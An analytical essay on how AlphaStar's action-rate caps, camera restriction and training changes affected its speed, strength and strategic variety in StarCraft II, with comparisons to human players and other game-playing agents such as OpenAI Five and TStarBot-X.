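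However, the human peaks are a poor guide to how fast people fight. A rate of 4,166 commands a minute is 69 a second, and nobody can press separate keys that quickly. The player must have been holding a key down, most likely to turn a large batch of larvae into soldiers. EPM doesn't discard these repeats because each one produces another soldier. This probably explains why the gap between AlphaStar and humans is widest for Zerg.

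The same problem could affect the 99.9th percentile. In a ten-minute game, a thousandth of the time is 0.6 seconds, so a short burst of production is enough to determine the figure. In the ten seconds of Sotala's play that Korzekwa examined, about a third of the actions came from holding down a key. If the same were true of the humans' fastest moments here, their figures would fall to about 447 for Terran and 493 for Protoss, slightly below AlphaStar's. A third may be too high for Terran and Protoss, which don't have larvae, but the calculation shows that little of the gap might remain in combat.

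Vinyals and colleagues did not report action rates in combat separately. If people were fastest while producing soldiers and AlphaStar was fastest while fighting, as in January, AlphaStar could have lower peaks than people overall and still issue more commands in every battle. The figures show that its bursts were within the range the game records for people, but they don't rule out a speed advantage in combat.

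Players shared dozens of replays of ladder games against suspected AlphaStar accounts. In those Korzekwa examined, the agent's speed peaked at about 380 APM, outside combat. That is well below the January version's combat peaks of about 500 APM or more, and a little below his estimate of the human ceiling in combat, though above the usual human range.

Korzekwa said he analysed these games less carefully than the earlier ones. Nobody had confirmed that the accounts belonged to AlphaStar, and PC Gamer's *The StarCraft 2 AI that kicked ass in January* reported that several experimental variants would take part, so he may not have seen the final agents. His figure is also lower than the maximum EPM in the table, even though EPM is supposed to leave some actions out. The most likely reason is that his software counts actions differently from the game.

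Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional player who advised the project, said in DeepMind's October announcement that AlphaStar had "the reflexes and speed of the best pros". Given his description and Korzekwa's check, the tighter limit probably removed most of the January version's advantage in speed, though it did not remove the advantage in precision.

### Why the drop from 7,000 is hard to interpret

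In January, DeepMind's internal leaderboard listed its two newest Protoss agents above 7,000 MMR. The October version's Protoss agent was rated 6,275, at least 725 points lower. If both ratings were on the same scale, the January agents should win about 90% of games between them. The tighter limits may not explain the whole gap, because several other things had also changed.

The January and October figures are probably on different scales, because the first was an internal estimate from games between agents and the second came from games against people.

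The October agents also had a harder task. The January version played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map, while each October agent had to face all three races on four maps. The gap remains even if we count only the October Protoss agent's 14 games against Protoss, in which its rating was 6,196. But that agent had spent much of its training learning to play against Terran and Zerg.

The camera is a less convincing explanation. A poster in the discussion of *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* said DeepMind estimated that the camera lowered the rating by about 200 points. The camera prototype was still rated above 7,000 after that reduction, and the October camera was less strict.

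Other changes should have made the October version stronger, including its longer training and the exploiters in its league. And in DeepMind's experiment with seven action limits, doubling the October limit made the agent weaker. That experiment used only games between agents, though, and very fast unit control may help more against people, who can't match it. The tighter limits could therefore have lowered the October version's rating against people by several hundred points or by almost nothing. To measure the effect, DeepMind would have needed to train an agent with the January limits and the October version's races, maps and camera, and enter it in the same ladder.

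### Games against top professionals

Scientific American reported that the final agents often faced professionals on the ladder, but Vinyals and colleagues give no separate record for those games. They report that AlphaStar's win rate closely matched what Blizzard's formula predicts from the gap between two players' ratings, so the formula should give a reasonable estimate of how often AlphaStar would beat a professional with a known rating.

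Wünsch's rating was about 6,335. The formula predicts that the Protoss agent would win 46% of its games against him, the Terran agent 31% and the Zerg agent 19%. Before DeepMind published its results, Korzekwa had guessed from players' reports that AlphaStar's rating did not make it the favourite in a rematch with Wünsch.

Scientific American noted that AlphaStar had not been able to beat the world's best player, as programs had done in chess and Go. A few days later, it reportedly beat one of the best, Sotala. *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* (Mamiit, 2019) reports that Blizzard set up computers at its fan convention on 1 and 2 November where visitors could play against AlphaStar. On a StarCraft forum, franzji (2019) linked to a video from the convention, and a user in the discussion wrote that AlphaStar had beaten Sotala 4–1, citing two tweets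 by Wünsch.

Another user replied that Sotala had been unable to use his own equipment or set up his hotkeys. This is a serious handicap for a professional, whose speed depends on years of practice with the same keys. The first user said both sides had played Zerg, but another thought Protoss had been involved.

The result is more surprising if the agent played Zerg. Sotala was presumably rated at least as high as Wünsch. Against a player with Wünsch's rating, the Zerg agent would win at least four games out of five about once in 200 attempts, and the Protoss agent about once in seven. If the score is right and both sides played Zerg, either the unfamiliar setup hurt Sotala badly or the agent was much better than its ladder rating suggests. We can't tell which from five informal games, and they are weak evidence that a speed-limited AlphaStar could beat the best players under normal conditions.

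### Opponents who know what they are facing

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the trial did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Its anonymity was meant to prevent such exploitation. An opponent who lost to a strange attack usually had no reason to think about how a program would play, and probably wouldn't meet the same agent again soon.

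Because AlphaStar played anonymously, the trial was a fair measure of how it performs against strangers. Professionals earn their ratings against rivals who also study their replays and prepare for them, but they can adapt in return. The ladder agents couldn't. Upcomer's *DeepMind AI is joining Starcraft II players on ladder* reported that AlphaStar would not learn on its own during the trial, so a weakness that one player found would remain for the next unless DeepMind changed the agents.

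Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland and one of the Nature paper's reviewers, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. A user in the BlizzCon discussion went further after watching the replays and claimed that AlphaStar would repeatedly walk into the same trap, citing the longest game between Terran and Zerg as an example.

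The closest thing to a test of repeated play is still Komincz's exhibition game in January, which he won by repeating the same raid. The October version might have even more trouble with opponents who knew how it played, because it could rely less on speed. Fast, exact unit control keeps working after an opponent has seen it, but a surprising strategy may not.

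## Whether the tighter limits made the strategy more human-like

Two people who worked on the October version thought the action limits had improved its strategy. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Vinyals said AlphaStar's skills "were made possible because of the limitations we imposed". Wünsch called its earlier style "a little bit degenerate", because it often favoured one unit and won with a single, perfectly executed attack. He said he saw more diverse strategy "very quickly" after DeepMind restricted its APM, and he suggested that "more intelligence might emerge" when a program has less mechanical skill.

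A program can play more varied StarCraft without playing more like a person. It can also resemble a person in some respects, such as speed, unit control, choice of strategy, or response to a failed plan, but not in others. The action limits directly restricted only speed. They could affect the other respects only through training, much of which DeepMind changed at the same time.

### Speed and unit control

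The ladder figures suggest that the limits brought AlphaStar's speed much closer to a person's, although it may still have issued more commands than people do during a fight.

But the cap holds AlphaStar to a human rate of actions without reproducing what limits human players. A commenter on Korzekwa's article argued that players' hands are fast enough to control units individually, and that they slow down in a real game because they have to work out what to do. A professional needs milliseconds for a decision that takes a beginner seconds, because years of practice have made the right moves instinctive. If so, people slow down most in unfamiliar situations, whereas the cap slows AlphaStar down when it has used up its actions, however familiar the situation is.

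The cap does force AlphaStar to choose which units to control, as people must. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that he wanted it to recognise when it couldn't control a group of units perfectly, move them away and come back to them later. The January version could take 50 actions in a five-second burst, so it had less reason to learn this.

In his statement for the Nature paper, Wünsch said that the October version of AlphaStar felt "very different" from the January one, better than people in some respects and worse in others. When he attacked in several places, AlphaStar no longer always noticed everything at once, which he attributed to the camera rather than the action limit. He also told Rock Paper Shotgun about clumsy mistakes, such as AlphaStar blowing up its own units with an ability that damages everything in an area.

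Some of AlphaStar's control still looked nothing like a person's. For example, it didn't need control groups because it could select any set of its units directly, however tight the action limit.

Other habits looked human but had no apparent use for AlphaStar. A viewer who had studied many of the ladder replays noticed that it destroyed small pieces of scenery outside its base. People do this to avoid clicking on the scenery by accident in a later battle. AlphaStar picks its targets from a list and can't misclick, so the viewer concluded that it had copied the habit from replays and kept it because the habit never lost it a game. The human prior would also have encouraged AlphaStar to keep the habit, since dropping it meant departing from the supervised agent.

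Learning from human games also probably explains why AlphaStar seldom used its ability to select units anywhere on the map. So apart from speed, most of what looked human in its control seems to have come from imitation or the camera restriction.

### Which agents Wünsch was comparing

Wünsch's testimony is the best evidence that the limits made AlphaStar's strategy more varied, but Rock Paper Shotgun does not report which agents he was comparing.

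If Wünsch meant the agents that beat him in December 2018, his description is hard to reconcile with what he and DeepMind said in January. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar had used a wide variety of units and build orders against him. Wünsch said that it had turned well-known strategies "on their head" and that some of its strategies were new to him. Each agent might still have relied on one unit and one attack, but he played each only once, so he couldn't have seen whether any would repeat its plan.

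He seems more likely to have meant agents that DeepMind trained between January and the ladder trial. He was advising the company on the limits at the time, and "very quickly" suggests that he watched successive versions as DeepMind introduced the new cap. If so, his testimony is more valuable, because fewer other things would have changed over a few weeks than between January and October. It is also harder to check, because the replays DeepMind published come from the January matches and the ladder.

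Wünsch probably knew AlphaStar's play better than any other professional, but he had also helped design the limits, co-written the paper, and given the interview alongside Vinyals. He presumably knew which version he was watching and what the change was meant to achieve, and people in that position tend to notice the improvement they expect, even when they are sincere.

He seems to have repeated the point at BlizzCon. One viewer, on the forum where franzji had linked to the video, took the main lesson of Wünsch's appearance to be that AlphaStar becomes more strategic when its mechanical abilities are weaker. The viewer added that Wünsch said AlphaStar had become more patient. This is a fan's paraphrase, and the patience could have come from longer training, since the January league had already given up its risky early attacks as it trained under the looser limits.

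The mechanism Wünsch describes is still plausible. Very good control made massed Stalkers a winning army in January, and an agent with such an army has little to gain from learning another. David Choi, a DeepMind researcher and one of the Nature paper's lead authors, argues similarly about chess in his 2020 thesis on human-like constraints. Chess with no time limit becomes a simpler problem of brute-force search, while chess with a microsecond per move becomes a test of efficient programming that leaves little room for planning. By the same reasoning, the strategies a StarCraft program learns should depend on how fast it can act. Choi's example also suggests that a limit can be too tight.

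### Whether the strategies were human ones

Other professionals said the October version's strategies were unlike those of human players. In DeepMind's October announcement, Schwimer said AlphaStar had a style entirely its own and called its play "unimaginably unusual". He attributed this to the league, where agents trained against one another. Komincz found it exciting that the agent had developed its strategies "differently from the human players".

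In January, by contrast, Komincz had said that AlphaStar used "a very human style of gameplay". These remarks don't establish whether the tighter limits made AlphaStar's strategy more or less human-like, because DeepMind chose the quotations for its own announcements and Komincz was not asked to compare the two versions on a common scale. Taken literally, they mean that the strategy became less human-like, so they don't support the claim that it became more so. Komincz also said that the action caps and the camera "now make for compelling games", but that comment is about fairness and entertainment.

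Some viewers of the ladder games saw much less variety than the professionals did. One remembered fast Banshees (Terran aircraft that can turn invisible) and a powerful Zerg attack with Roaches and Ravagers from three bases, but few other unusual strategies. Another thought AlphaStar's Terran play was laughable and claimed that its Zerg could only stake the whole game on a Ravager attack. Relying on one favoured unit and one decisive attack is close to what Wünsch called degenerate, even though this agent had the tighter limit.

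The second viewer was plainly exaggerating, and neither gave any figures. But DeepMind published the replays of all its ladder games, so anybody could count how often the Zerg agent made this attack in its 30 final games. A matching count isn't possible for the January version, because its eleven public games came from eleven different agents, and one game can't show how much an agent varies its play.

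### What AlphaStar did when a plan failed

AlphaStar seems to have been least human-like in how it responded to setbacks. Korzekwa lists several mistakes from the suspected ladder games that skilled human players almost never make. AlphaStar trapped its units inside their own base with its buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one cleverly placed enemy unit, and stuck with strategies that weren't working. Korzekwa notes that game-playing programs, including those for the original StarCraft, have long had flaws like these.

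AlphaStar also behaved strangely at the end of its game against Lowko. It had clearly lost, and a person would usually have conceded. Instead, it flew workers into Lowko's base to attack his units and lifted its buildings off the ground, which Terran players can do to move them or put them out of reach. DeepMind's training reward may explain this behaviour. A draw scored higher than a loss, and a player loses only when every building is gone, so floating the buildings away makes sense as a way to get a draw.

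Korzekwa published his article in September 2019, so he may not have been describing the final agents. The first accounts that players suspected of being AlphaStar won about 90 to 95% of their matches and reached Grandmaster, a far better record than the supervised agents could have achieved. These accounts probably belonged to the midpoint agents, which started on fresh accounts and so met weaker opponents at first. The final agents had 17 more days of training and may have made fewer of these mistakes.

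Komincz said in October that he could still spot weaknesses in AlphaStar's play, although he didn't name them. A viewer of the longest game between AlphaStar's Terran and a human Zerg player said that AlphaStar had excellent control and ran its economy well but was poor at prediction. According to the viewer, it repeatedly chased small groups of Zerglings (cheap, fast Zerg soldiers) or left a base undefended. The viewer guessed that both choices had worked often enough in training to become habits.

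Wünsch, however, praised AlphaStar for knowing "exactly when to engage or disengage". Both views could be right, because an agent could be excellent at deciding when to fight and still be bad at avoiding traps. Deciding whether to fight depends mostly on comparing two armies that AlphaStar can see, while avoiding a trap depends on guessing why the enemy has left something exposed.

Another viewer thought AlphaStar couldn't change its strategy during a game because it was a collection of specialised agents with no way to hand over control. That was a fair description of the January version. The October version used a single network for each race, with a memory of the whole game so far, so its design didn't prevent it from changing plans.

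Training may have discouraged it, however. To keep AlphaStar's strategies varied from game to game, DeepMind sometimes gave the main agents extra reward for matching a human replay, including the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared in it. The human player had chosen those units against a different opponent. An agent rewarded for building them has a reason to continue even when its current opponent has countered them, which could make it less flexible within a game. This is speculative, because DeepMind used the reward in only some games and gave the agents no replay to match on the ladder.

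### What else changed between January and October

Even if AlphaStar's strategy did become more varied, the action limit is only one possible cause:

| | January version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions in five seconds | 50 | 22, not counting duplicates |
| View | Whole map | Camera, with exceptions |
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three, against all three |
| Maps | One | Four on the ladder |
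| Version of the game | 4.6.2 | 4.9.3 on the ladder |
| League training | 14 days | 44 days |
| First agents in the league | Included agents from past experiments | Supervised agents only |
| Main source of variety in the league | Separate objectives for different agents | Exploiters and human strategies |
| Networks that people faced | A different one in each game | One for each race |
| Human data | Imitation and the human prior | The same, plus rewards for following human strategies |

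Several of these changes would make the play look more varied even under the old action limit. A Protoss agent that faces all three races needs a different army against each. New maps change which attacks are practical. Blizzard also adjusts unit strengths between game versions, so the best army in 2019 may not have been the best in 2018.

In its October announcement, DeepMind credits exploiters and imitation with keeping AlphaStar from concentrating on whichever strategies were easiest to improve. The action limit plays little part in DeepMind's explanation of the agent's range of strategies.

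Wünsch showed Rock Paper Shotgun his favourite example, a game in which AlphaStar had left a gap in a defensive wall of buildings and plugged it with a single unit, much as a good human player would. Vinyals attributed this to reinforcement learning, and "especially" to the league's exploiters, which would probably have slipped through any imperfect wall.

### How much the human data contributed

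Vinyals and colleagues tested the use of human data in the same small setup as their seven action limits. They added one use of human data at a time:

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only (the supervised agent) | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the supervised agent | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the supervised agent | 1,400 |
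| The same, with strategy statistics added | 1,540 |

DeepMind gave the agent summaries of human games, called strategy statistics, and sometimes rewarded it for matching them. These statistics include the order in which a player built the first 20 buildings and units.

When the supervised agent, which had learned by imitation, trained further without a penalty for departing from human play, its rating rose by only 84 points. Adding the penalty raised it another 380. Without the penalty, the agent presumably drifted away from human strategies before it had learned to use them well.

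The agent with no human data ended up far below even the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, which was rated 418. It presumably had the same action limit as the others, so the limit alone didn't lead to sensible play. But this training run was short, and Silver said in January that an early agent had learned, entirely by playing itself, to beat the built-in opponents with basic strategies.

The strategy statistics added 140 points, nearly the same as the 148-point difference between the standard limit and no limit. The penalty added more than twice as much as either. Human data therefore affected the agent's strength at least as much as the action limit did.

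A stronger agent doesn't necessarily use more varied strategies, however, and the choice of test opponents may have favoured the agents that used more human data. Seventeen of those opponents followed strategies that DeepMind had picked from human play. An agent that had practised such strategies against itself would have been better prepared to beat them.

The limit and the human data may also have worked together. The strategies in the replays suit players with human hands. An agent that can act much faster has more to gain by abandoning them, so the same penalty for doing so will restrain it less. A tighter limit brings human strategies closer to the best the agent can do, so it has less to gain by dropping them. If so, Wünsch could be right that variety increased when the limit came in, and DeepMind could also be right that the variety originally came from people.

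### What the unit charts show

Vinyals and colleagues charted the average number of each combat unit that the Protoss agents built during the 44 days of league training. Unlike the main agents, the exploiters "rapidly explore different unit compositions".

These agents' roles in the league can explain the difference between them, but the action limit can't, because it was presumably the same for all of them. The training system regularly reset the main exploiters to the supervised agent, and reset the league exploiters about a quarter of the time it saved a copy of them. It never reset the main agents. The supervised agent could build every Protoss unit, so each reset gave an exploiter the full human repertoire again and another chance to specialise in a different part of it.

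The Nature paper also presents the league's changing mix of units as a sign of "diverse strategic progression". But change over time is different from variety at any one time. An agent that built only Stalkers in the first week and only Carriers in the fifth would have only one plan at a time. Averages also hide variety, because an agent that builds half Stalkers and half Zealots in every game has the same average as one that builds only Stalkers in half its games and only Zealots in the other half.

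Another chart in the paper is closer to what's needed, because it shows the units that the supervised and final Protoss agents built over multiple games against themselves. But it compares play before and after reinforcement learning, not under loose and tight limits.

In his thesis, Choi reports about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles among the league's Protoss agents, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at least 70% of the time. Only about 200 of these cycles involved main agents alone.

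Main agents were a minority of the league, but this explains little of the difference. Judging by DeepMind's training speed and its schedule for saving copies, they made up roughly a third of the Protoss agents. If cycles were equally common in every group, about one in 30, or around 100,000, would have involved only main agents. The actual number was much smaller, which suggests that each new main agent mostly improved on the last one instead of swapping one speciality for another.

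Most of the league's specialised strategies belonged to the exploiters, but people on the ladder played only the main agents. Those players encountered the exploiters' strategies only through what the main agents had learned from them. A main agent could still have mastered several strategies, so its range wasn't necessarily narrow.

### An experiment that would isolate the limit

To find out whether the limit made AlphaStar's strategy more varied, DeepMind would have to train the same agent under several limits, keep everything else fixed and measure the variety of its play. It did most of this in the experiment with seven action limits, but reported only how strong the agents were.

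One simple measure is the effective number of strategies. A researcher would sort an agent's games by the army it built and work out the share *p* of games that fall into each group. The effective number is

exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*).

An agent that divides its games evenly between three armies scores 3, while one that builds one army in 90% of its games and two others in 5% each scores about 1.5. If Wünsch is right, the score should be lower for the agents with twice the standard limit or no limit than for the standard agent. If it's about the same for all of them, the variety probably came from the league, the human data or the wider range of opponents.

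The number doesn't measure how human the strategies are. An agent that built every Protoss unit equally often would score very highly, though no one on the ladder plays that way. The researcher would also need to compare each agent's mix of armies with the mix used by human players of similar strength against the same race on the same map.

Measuring judgement requires a separate test. A scripted opponent could open every game the same way, then in half of them switch to an army that beats whatever the agent is building. The researcher would record whether the agent scouted the switch and how soon it changed its own production. This would show whether tighter limits make an agent more adaptable or just give it more plans to stick with.

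DeepMind could also repeat the training with weaker and stronger versions of the human prior, to see whether the limit still matters when imitation has less influence. That would be expensive, but counting the armies would be cheap if the company kept its seven agents. A few hundred games from each would be enough for a first answer, with no new training.

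## Other ways to limit speed, and results from other agents

*Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) gives a rough count of strategies in AlphaStar's ladder games, based on 90 replays, 30 for each race. Liu found that the Zerg agent followed one plan in 28 of its 30 games (93.3%), building a second base and then producing Ravagers. If the other two games each followed a plan of their own, the agent's effective number of strategies was about 1.3.

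Liu also found the Protoss agent's play dull, because most of its games relied on harassing the opponent with Adepts (light infantry) and Oracles. Attacks grouped under one label can differ in timing and size, but the Zerg figure still makes it hard to argue that the October limit gave AlphaStar a rich set of strategies.

Liu wanted to restrict such programs further, until their mechanics were weaker than a person's. Other critics wanted a different kind of limit altogether.

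### Fairness and richer strategy

People proposed new limits for two reasons. One was to make the comparison with humans fair, which requires the program's speed, accuracy, reactions and attention to match a person's. The other was to push the program towards richer strategy, which can involve limits much harsher than anything a person faces. A commenter on Korzekwa's article drew this distinction and thought DeepMind should have chosen the second aim, because matching a person on every measure takes an enormous amount of calibration.

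Liu presents his proposal as a way to make the comparison fairer, but he wants weaker mechanics because he thinks they would force the program to use cleverer tactics. He did not test this.

A win would at least be easier to interpret if the program were slower and clumsier than its opponent, because fast clicking couldn't explain it. A loss would be much less informative, because a program with good strategy can still lose if its mechanics are poor.

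Even giving an agent exactly human mechanical limits might not produce varied play. Human professionals massed ghosts until Blizzard weakened Snipe, so the variety in human StarCraft depends partly on Blizzard's repeated rule changes.

### What each limit would change

| Limit | Advantage it reduces | What it leaves | Where an agent might shift its effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window of about one second | Bursts | Exact aim, fast reactions, free choice of units | Single orders to many units |
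| A tighter cap on effective actions | Fast play with little waste | Exact aim, fast reactions, short bursts | The few commands worth most |
| Click error that grows with speed | Precision, and bursts that need it | Fast reactions, exact information | Large targets and units that need little control |
| A fixed delay of 400–500 ms | Reactions | Speed, exact aim, control on several fronts | Orders planned in advance |
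| Screen pixels and a simulated mouse | Exact unit data, free choice of units, orders off screen | Fast and exact mouse movement | Fights that fit on one screen |

Both of AlphaStar's caps let it use five seconds' worth of actions in a second or two. If DeepMind had added a shorter window to the October cap, such as a limit of six actions a second, the agent would have needed almost four seconds to use its 22 actions. If rescuing a Stalker takes two orders, it could have rescued three Stalkers a second, one at a time.

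But AlphaStar could select any set of units with one action, so it could wait half a second and pull back every badly damaged Stalker together instead of rescuing them one at a time. An agent gains more from grouping its orders like this when the window is shorter.

**A cap on effective actions.** Liu suggests limiting programs to 180 EPM, measured over the past five seconds, and also trying 150 and 120. A limit of 180 allows 15 actions in five seconds, and 120 allows 10. The October cap already ignored duplicates, so this is mostly a tighter version of the same rule. In DeepMind's experiment, an agent allowed 11 actions was about as strong as one allowed 22, so a cap of 15 would probably weaken AlphaStar only slightly, though the effect on its strategy is unknown.

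Liu gives a good example of why the cap shouldn't use ordinary APM. At one point in a ladder game, the human was playing at 461 APM and AlphaStar at 221, but the human's EPM was 48 and AlphaStar's was 221. Across all the Protoss agent's games, Liu's averages imply that 91% of its actions were effective, compared with 62% of its opponents'.

Liu then argues that AlphaStar's advantage was larger than the original averages show, because it spent fewer actions on the camera. After removing camera moves, he gets about 124 effective actions a minute (EPM) for AlphaStar and 78 for people, a lead of 58%. This estimate is probably too high. If the game's EPM counter ignores camera moves, as its APM counter does, Liu subtracted them twice, and AlphaStar's lead was the 18% in the original averages.

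**Click error.** Liu also proposes that between 5% and 20% of a program's actions should go wrong. A fixed error rate affects slow clicks as much as hurried ones, so slowing down doesn't make the agent more accurate. In the Reddit session, one commenter suggested that a click made 100 milliseconds after the last one should land at random within a wide area, while a click made after a ten-second pause should be perfectly accurate.

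Another suggested Fitts's law, a standard model of how long people take to point at something. In its original form, the time is

*T* = *a* + *b* log₂(2*D*/*W*),

where *D* is the distance to the target, *W* is its width, and researchers estimate *a* and *b* from people's movements. A program could use any time it liked, but a click made in less than *T* would be likely to miss.

If, for illustration, *a* and *b* are both a tenth of a second, clicking on a soldier three-quarters of a game unit wide takes 0.4 seconds from three units away and 0.7 seconds from 24 units away. A player could make about 12 accurate clicks in five seconds within one small fight, but only about 7 when jumping back and forth across the screen. This limit would make it harder to control separated groups as well as to aim quickly.

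The agent could still avoid difficult clicks by ordering its army to attack towards an open patch of ground, or by building units that fight well without individual attention. For AlphaStar, that might have meant building fewer Stalkers and more Immortals, which is roughly what the critics wanted.

The commenter who separated the two aims thought a signal delay of 400 to 500 milliseconds could replace all the other limits. The Stalker might be dead by the time an order to retreat arrived, so giving the order quickly or aiming it perfectly would help little. The agent would have to predict how the fight would go, which the commenter expected to favour longer-term thinking.

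That delay is about four times the unavoidable part of AlphaStar's October delay, and well above the quarter of a second people typically need to react to something they see. It therefore serves the aim of richer strategy better than the aim of fairness. But an agent can learn to allow for a constant delay. For example, it could retreat each Stalker half a second earlier and still give orders on three fronts at once.

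An agent that saw only the screen and acted with a mouse would have to find its units by sight and select them much as a person does, which is hard to learn. Liu compared a human-like interface with the raw interface on a small task, building up a Protoss economy at the start of a game. By his count, a correct action was one of about 17 million possibilities on the raw interface and one of 35 million billion on the human-like one. The agent using the raw interface learned the task, while the other agent's results did not improve.

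The computing power required is another obstacle. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a battle game between two teams of five, received lists of data instead of images. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that drawing every frame would have multiplied the computing they needed many times over. Even if the agent played from images, it could move a simulated mouse faster and more accurately than any human hand unless the mouse was also limited.

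### Programs with slower reactions

The best test of a fixed delay comes from *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a fast fighting game. The agents in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reacted in 33 milliseconds, while people need more than 200. The paper names this as the main criticism of the agents. The researchers chose the character Captain Falcon partly because his attacks take about 250 milliseconds to start, so quick reactions help him less than they help other characters.

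In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) trained agents with different delays. In *Melee*, delays of up to 250 milliseconds made the agents do much worse against the hardest built-in opponent. Delays of up to 333 milliseconds also lowered scores in most of the six Atari games tested.

They recovered part of the loss by giving the agent a network that predicts what the game will look like when its action takes effect. They tested this against the top player in the United Kingdom, who was ranked 41st in the world:

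| Approximate reaction time | Prediction | Days of training | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 ms | No | 7 | 0 of 6 |
| 208 ms | Yes | 3 | 3 of 8 |
| 242 ms | Yes | 10 | 2 of 7 |

The games are few, but they suggest that delay alone may not force a program to plan. The agent with prediction learned to compensate for the delay and still fought well. It could also act every second frame, or 1,800 times a minute, because Firoiu and colleagues had limited only its reactions. They suggested that human constraints might lead to "more interesting and relatable strategies", but they measured scores and wins, not strategy.

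DeepMind's agents for the first-person shooter *Quake III Arena* saw the game as pixels but still had an advantage over people in speed and precision. They used a simulated game controller to play Capture the Flag, in which teams try to take each other's flag and "tag" opponents to send them back to their starting point. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) reports that the agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and that 80% of their tags hit, compared with 48% for people.

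The agents saw in less detail than people do, however, and this seems to have affected how they fought. They made only 0.5% of their tags at long range, compared with 17% for people.

Jaderberg and colleagues then made trained agents less accurate without letting them learn to compensate. At human-like accuracy, the agents still beat a team of the game's built-in bots more often than people did, although their average lead in flags was about the same as people's. Slowing their responses to up to 375 milliseconds did not change their chance of winning, and at 448 milliseconds they still won 85% of their games.

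For a later study, DeepMind trained agents with a 267-millisecond delay from the start. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) reports that strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, intermediate players won 12%, and people looking for weaknesses to exploit won 30%. In the earlier study, two professional game testers had won 25% against agents without the delay, so the delay doesn't seem to have weakened the agents much.

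The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did but captured, picked up and recovered flags more often, which suggests they won by pursuing the objective rather than by shooting better. But DeepMind didn't compare their behaviour with that of agents without a delay, so the figures don't show whether slower reactions changed their strategy. The team could have tested this with the method it used to compare agents with people, which sorted two-second stretches of play into 32 kinds of behaviour.

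OpenAI's Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, is the strongest example of a program winning with human-like reactions. It responded in 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. In April 2019, it beat the world champions 2–0, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

OpenAI chose this delay partly to save computing power, and Berner and colleagues don't compare it with other delays. The delay also left the program with several advantages. The program received all the available information at once, while a person has to click around for it, and it could act 450 times a minute for each of its five heroes. It didn't need to control a large army, because a Dota 2 player mostly directs a single hero, and OpenAI removed items that let a player control several units. Its success is therefore weak evidence about how to limit a program that can manage twenty Stalkers separately.

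Berner and colleagues say the program's style is difficult to analyse rigorously, but they describe it informally. Early in training, it risked games on large group fights and couldn't recover if it fell behind. Later, it learned to avoid fights when behind and to give resources to its strongest heroes, as people do. It still moved heroes around the map more than people do and took more precisely judged risks with badly damaged heroes. They attribute these changes to further training and don't mention a tighter limit. This is another reason to be careful about crediting AlphaStar's patience in October to its action cap.

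### StarCraft II programs after AlphaStar

*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still presents AlphaStar as the milestone in StarCraft II. Of the programs that followed it, TStarBot-X offers the best evidence about variety. Han, Xiong and colleagues built it at the Chinese company Tencent to play Zerg against Zerg on one map, and described it in *TStarBot-X* (2020). It did not have to move a camera. In its games against people, it averaged 232 APM and 196 EPM, with peaks of 609 and 519, all lower than the figures for AlphaStar's Zerg agent.

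Han and colleagues first copied AlphaStar's league on a much smaller scale, generating games at about 1/73 of DeepMind's rate. In several runs, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, a rush with Zerglings or a push with Roaches. The other agents in the league also used very few kinds of unit.

The team then trained separate supervised agents on human games that featured particular units or strategies, and used them as starting points for new exploiters. They also used simple rules to teach the main agent facts such as which building each unit requires. The exploiters produced much more varied armies. This is better evidence about the cause of variety than anything from AlphaStar's two versions, because the team saw variety collapse and recover in its own league. The changes they describe don't include a tighter action limit.

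After 57 days of training, TStarBot-X beat two players from the Master league, just below Grandmaster, 11–0 and 13–0. It also beat two Grandmasters, 7–0 and 4–1. These results are impressive for a program with lower peak action rates than AlphaStar, but the players weren't necessarily professionals, and they had to use a camera while TStarBot-X didn't.

Another program, SCC, beat professionals in June 2020, according to Liu. It used the raw interface, and Liu infers from videos that it had no camera. It averaged 250 to 400 APM, which he converts to about 295 EPM by assuming that SCC wasted the same share of its actions as AlphaStar. If he is right, SCC's average speed was 40 to 60% higher than AlphaStar's October agents' speed. Its wins therefore don't show that a program can beat professionals under human-like limits. AlphaStar's reported win over Sotala at BlizzCon comes closer to showing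 this, but Sotala was playing on unfamiliar equipment.

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), from DeepMind, reports agents that trained only on human replays and won 90% of their games against an earlier AlphaStar agent that had learned by imitation. This win rate measures the agents' strength against another program, not how varied their strategies were.

### Programs that decide slowly

Programs that make decisions slowly offer a test of whether slow control by itself leads to good strategy. Researchers have built several that choose general orders, such as "expand" or "attack", and leave ordinary game code to carry them out. The agent in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for StarCraft by Abstract Forward Models and Transfer Learning* (2019) made a decision every two seconds. It won 5–0 against a novice and 4–1 against a player from the Gold league, which is well below Master.

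Both players had agreed not to block the entrance to their base with buildings, because the agent had never faced this tactic in training. AlphaStar had a similar weakness despite its faster control. In one replay that Liu describes, its Zerglings kept running back and forth in front of a wall of buildings.

Newer programs use language models to make decisions. In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), the model chooses whether to produce units, construct buildings, research technology or take other actions. Its instructions can include the name of a strategy from similar past games, so some of its strategy comes from those games rather than from how fast it plays.

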